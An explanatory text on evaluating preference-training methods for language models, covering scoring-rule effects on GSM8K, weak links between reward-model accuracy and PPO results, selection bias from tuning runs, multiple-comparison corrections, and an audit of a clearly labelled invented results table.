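Whether SFT appears to help can depend on how a test is scored. GSM8K has a strict score, which accepts only a final answer in the prescribed format, and a flexible score, which also accepts a number found elsewhere in the text. In Xiaoyi Li's experiments with the 3B model, SFT raised the strict score from 10.7 to 18.4 per cent but lowered the flexible score from 62.9 to about 45 per cent.

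The 7B results also depend on the scoring rule. SimPO beat SFT by 85.8 to 76.4 per cent under strict scoring, but the gaps Li reports between strict and flexible scores imply flexible scores of about 81 per cent for SimPO and 80 per cent for SFT. Almost all of SimPO's lead therefore came from format. The gains also did not always carry over to another mathematics test. At 1.5 billion weights, SFT led DPO by 5.3 points on GSM8K, the source of the training problems, but by only 0.5 on the harder MATH test.

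Knowledge tests, reward-model accuracy, scores from a reward model used as judge, and human choice can conflict because each measures something different. Knowledge tests can miss a collapse in written answers, as they did with SPIN. Reward-model accuracy measures the scoring network, not a trained language model. When one reward model judges every arm, its errors affect all the scores, and it favours an arm trained against a similar reward. Human raters may prefer a fluent answer with an error they didn't notice.

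Researchers have tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the language model trained with it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between the two the "proxy gap". The most informative experiment, in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), used each reward model in two ways. The first was best-of-N selection, in which one SFT model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and the reward model picked one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers over seven tests.

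With PPO, the relationship between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the trained model nearly disappeared. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8B SFT model from Tülu 3 against 17 reward models. Very inaccurate reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all produced models about as good as DPO did. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the model being trained, or was trained on different prompts.

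Best-of-N only needs the reward model to rank a few answers correctly, while PPO also responds to the size of the differences between scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the reward model's accuracy unchanged, but it has the same effect on the ideal model, $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, as dividing $\beta$ by ten. PPO training also moves the language model towards answers unlike any in the benchmark.

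Two other studies found weak links between reward model accuracy and training results. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also used GRPO to train the Tülu 3 SFT model against 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in results, while accuracy on the study's own benchmark explained more than 60 per cent. In *R-Align* (2026), a reward model's accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the trained models' performance, while a measure that also checks the reasons behind each verdict reached 0.95. Each study proposed the measure that it favours, so the high figures need confirmation by others. The accuracies in *R-Align* also ranged only from 73 to 76 per cent, and a narrow range weakens any correlation.

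AIHF's reward model beat the comparison-only one by 1.5 points on the older RewardBench, and the whole gain came from reasoning pairs. If a spread of almost 19 points can leave PPO results unchanged, a 1.5-point lead is very weak evidence that training with AIHF's reward model would produce a better language model.

### Look for the discarded runs

Reporting the best of several settings favours the arm with more tries. If five versions of a combined method are equally good, and their scores differ only by independent random errors with the same standard deviation, the best score will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above their true level. With ten versions, it will be 1.54 above. On 500 prompts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so choosing the best of five weights on the test prompts raises the reported win rate by about 2.6 points through chance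 alone. The increase is somewhat smaller when all versions answer the same prompts, because their errors are partly shared. Direct AIHF's small lead over DPO may be partly due to this effect.

Xu and colleagues' DPO sweeps show how much a gain over SFT depends on the settings. Starting from one 8B SFT model, they ran ordinary DPO in 60 configurations, and the ten best raised the average over 16 tests by 3.5 to 4.1 points. They then tried 16 configurations of a version that divides $\beta$ by the answer's length, and the best gained 5.5 points. With the same $\beta$ and a learning rate a hundred times smaller, the gain was zero, and six of the 16 configurations did not improve on SFT. A paper with a single untuned DPO run could therefore have reported anything from a loss to a gain of more than five points.

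Runs with nearly the same average also differed on individual tests. Among the ten best ordinary DPO runs, scores on the IFEval instruction test ranged from 56.7 to 66.3, against 60.1 for the SFT model. The run with the lowest IFEval score had the highest AlpacaEval score, 44.4. DPO would therefore appear to harm instruction following if the run were chosen by AlpacaEval, and to improve it if the run were chosen by IFEval.

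The online DPO setting that worked best at 8B did not carry over to an older 70B SFT model, where it shortened answers from 280 to 160 tokens and lowered the coding score from 60.5 to 44.3. A lower learning rate with a larger $\beta$ kept the coding score at about 60 and doubled the average gain. Some gains also disappeared when training started from a different checkpoint. Adding fixed pairs to online DPO raised the average by 0.9 points on one intermediate checkpoint, but online DPO alone did as well when Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on four final checkpoints.

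Xu and colleagues kept six benchmarks out of all their decisions, so results on those six can be used to check for overfitting to the rest. Preference training raised the 8B model's average by 5.5 points on the benchmarks they tuned on and by 2.4 on the held-out six. For the 70B model, the gains were 5.9 and 0.7. Overfitting explains at most part of the difference, because the held-out six include no chat tests, where DPO helps most. But the held-out gains better show what DPO adds on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

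Statistical tests need a correction for the number of comparisons. Xiaoyi Li compared 19 variants with ordinary DPO, using five seeds each. ORPO, which combines an SFT term and a preference term in one loss, scored 53.9 per cent on GSM8K against DPO's 49.8. If the two methods were equally good, a lead like this would arise by chance about once in 75 experiments. But 19 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about one false positive by chance, so Li required a probability below 0.26 per cent, and ORPO's lead did not qualify. SFT alone scored 54.4 per cent in separate runs, so ORPO would not have led the better single method even if its lead over DPO were real.

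The remedy is to choose the weight on one set of prompts, retrain with new seeds and then test once on another set. *Learning Where It Matters* follows part of this procedure by reporting its development seed separately from the others. On three new seeds, its method scored 3.5, 3.5 and 2.3 points higher than SimPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

### Auditing an invented table

Suppose a team compares three trained models with the model they all started from, using a language model to judge 500 contests for each. The combined arm adds an SFT term to DPO, and each arm was trained once. All the numbers are invented.

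| Arm | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate without ties | Length-controlled win rate | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 205 | 120 | 175 | 53.9% | 54.5% | 310 |
| DPO | 221 | 110 | 169 | 56.7% | 55.0% | 360 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 244 | 100 | 156 | 61.0% | 55.6% | 420 |

The team claims that combining the data beats the better single arm by 4.3 points. Counting ties as half a win reduces the win rates to 58.8 and 55.2 per cent and the lead to 3.6 points. The margin of error is about 5.4 points, so the lead could be zero.

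The team's appendix reports win rates for five weights of the SFT term, all tested on these 500 prompts: 55.8, 57.1, 58.0, 58.6 and 61.0 per cent. The best is 2.9 points above the average of 58.1, but the best of five equally good versions would be about 2.8 points above the average by chance. The average is therefore a safer estimate of what the SFT term achieves, and it is 1.4 points higher than DPO's win rate. If the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, two single runs of the same recipe would typically differ by more than 1.4 points.

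The combined model's answers are also 60 tokens longer than the DPO model's. Controlling for length cuts its lead from 4.3 points to 0.6, so most of the original lead may come from the judge favouring longer answers. When people compared the two models directly on 120 prompts, they preferred the combined model 63 times. That is 52.5 per cent with a margin of error of 9 points, which is consistent with both a useful gain and no gain.

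The table shows only that DPO probably improves on the untrained model, and that gain is marginal after controlling for length. To find out whether the demonstrations add anything, the team should choose the weight using other prompts, train both arms with three new seeds and compare them directly. A margin of error of 2 points requires 2,400 decided comparisons, or about 3,000 prompts if a fifth end in ties, and human raters should check a few hundred. If the combined model wins 52 per cent or less of the decided comparisons, the team has not demonstrated a gain and should keep the simpler DPO recipe.
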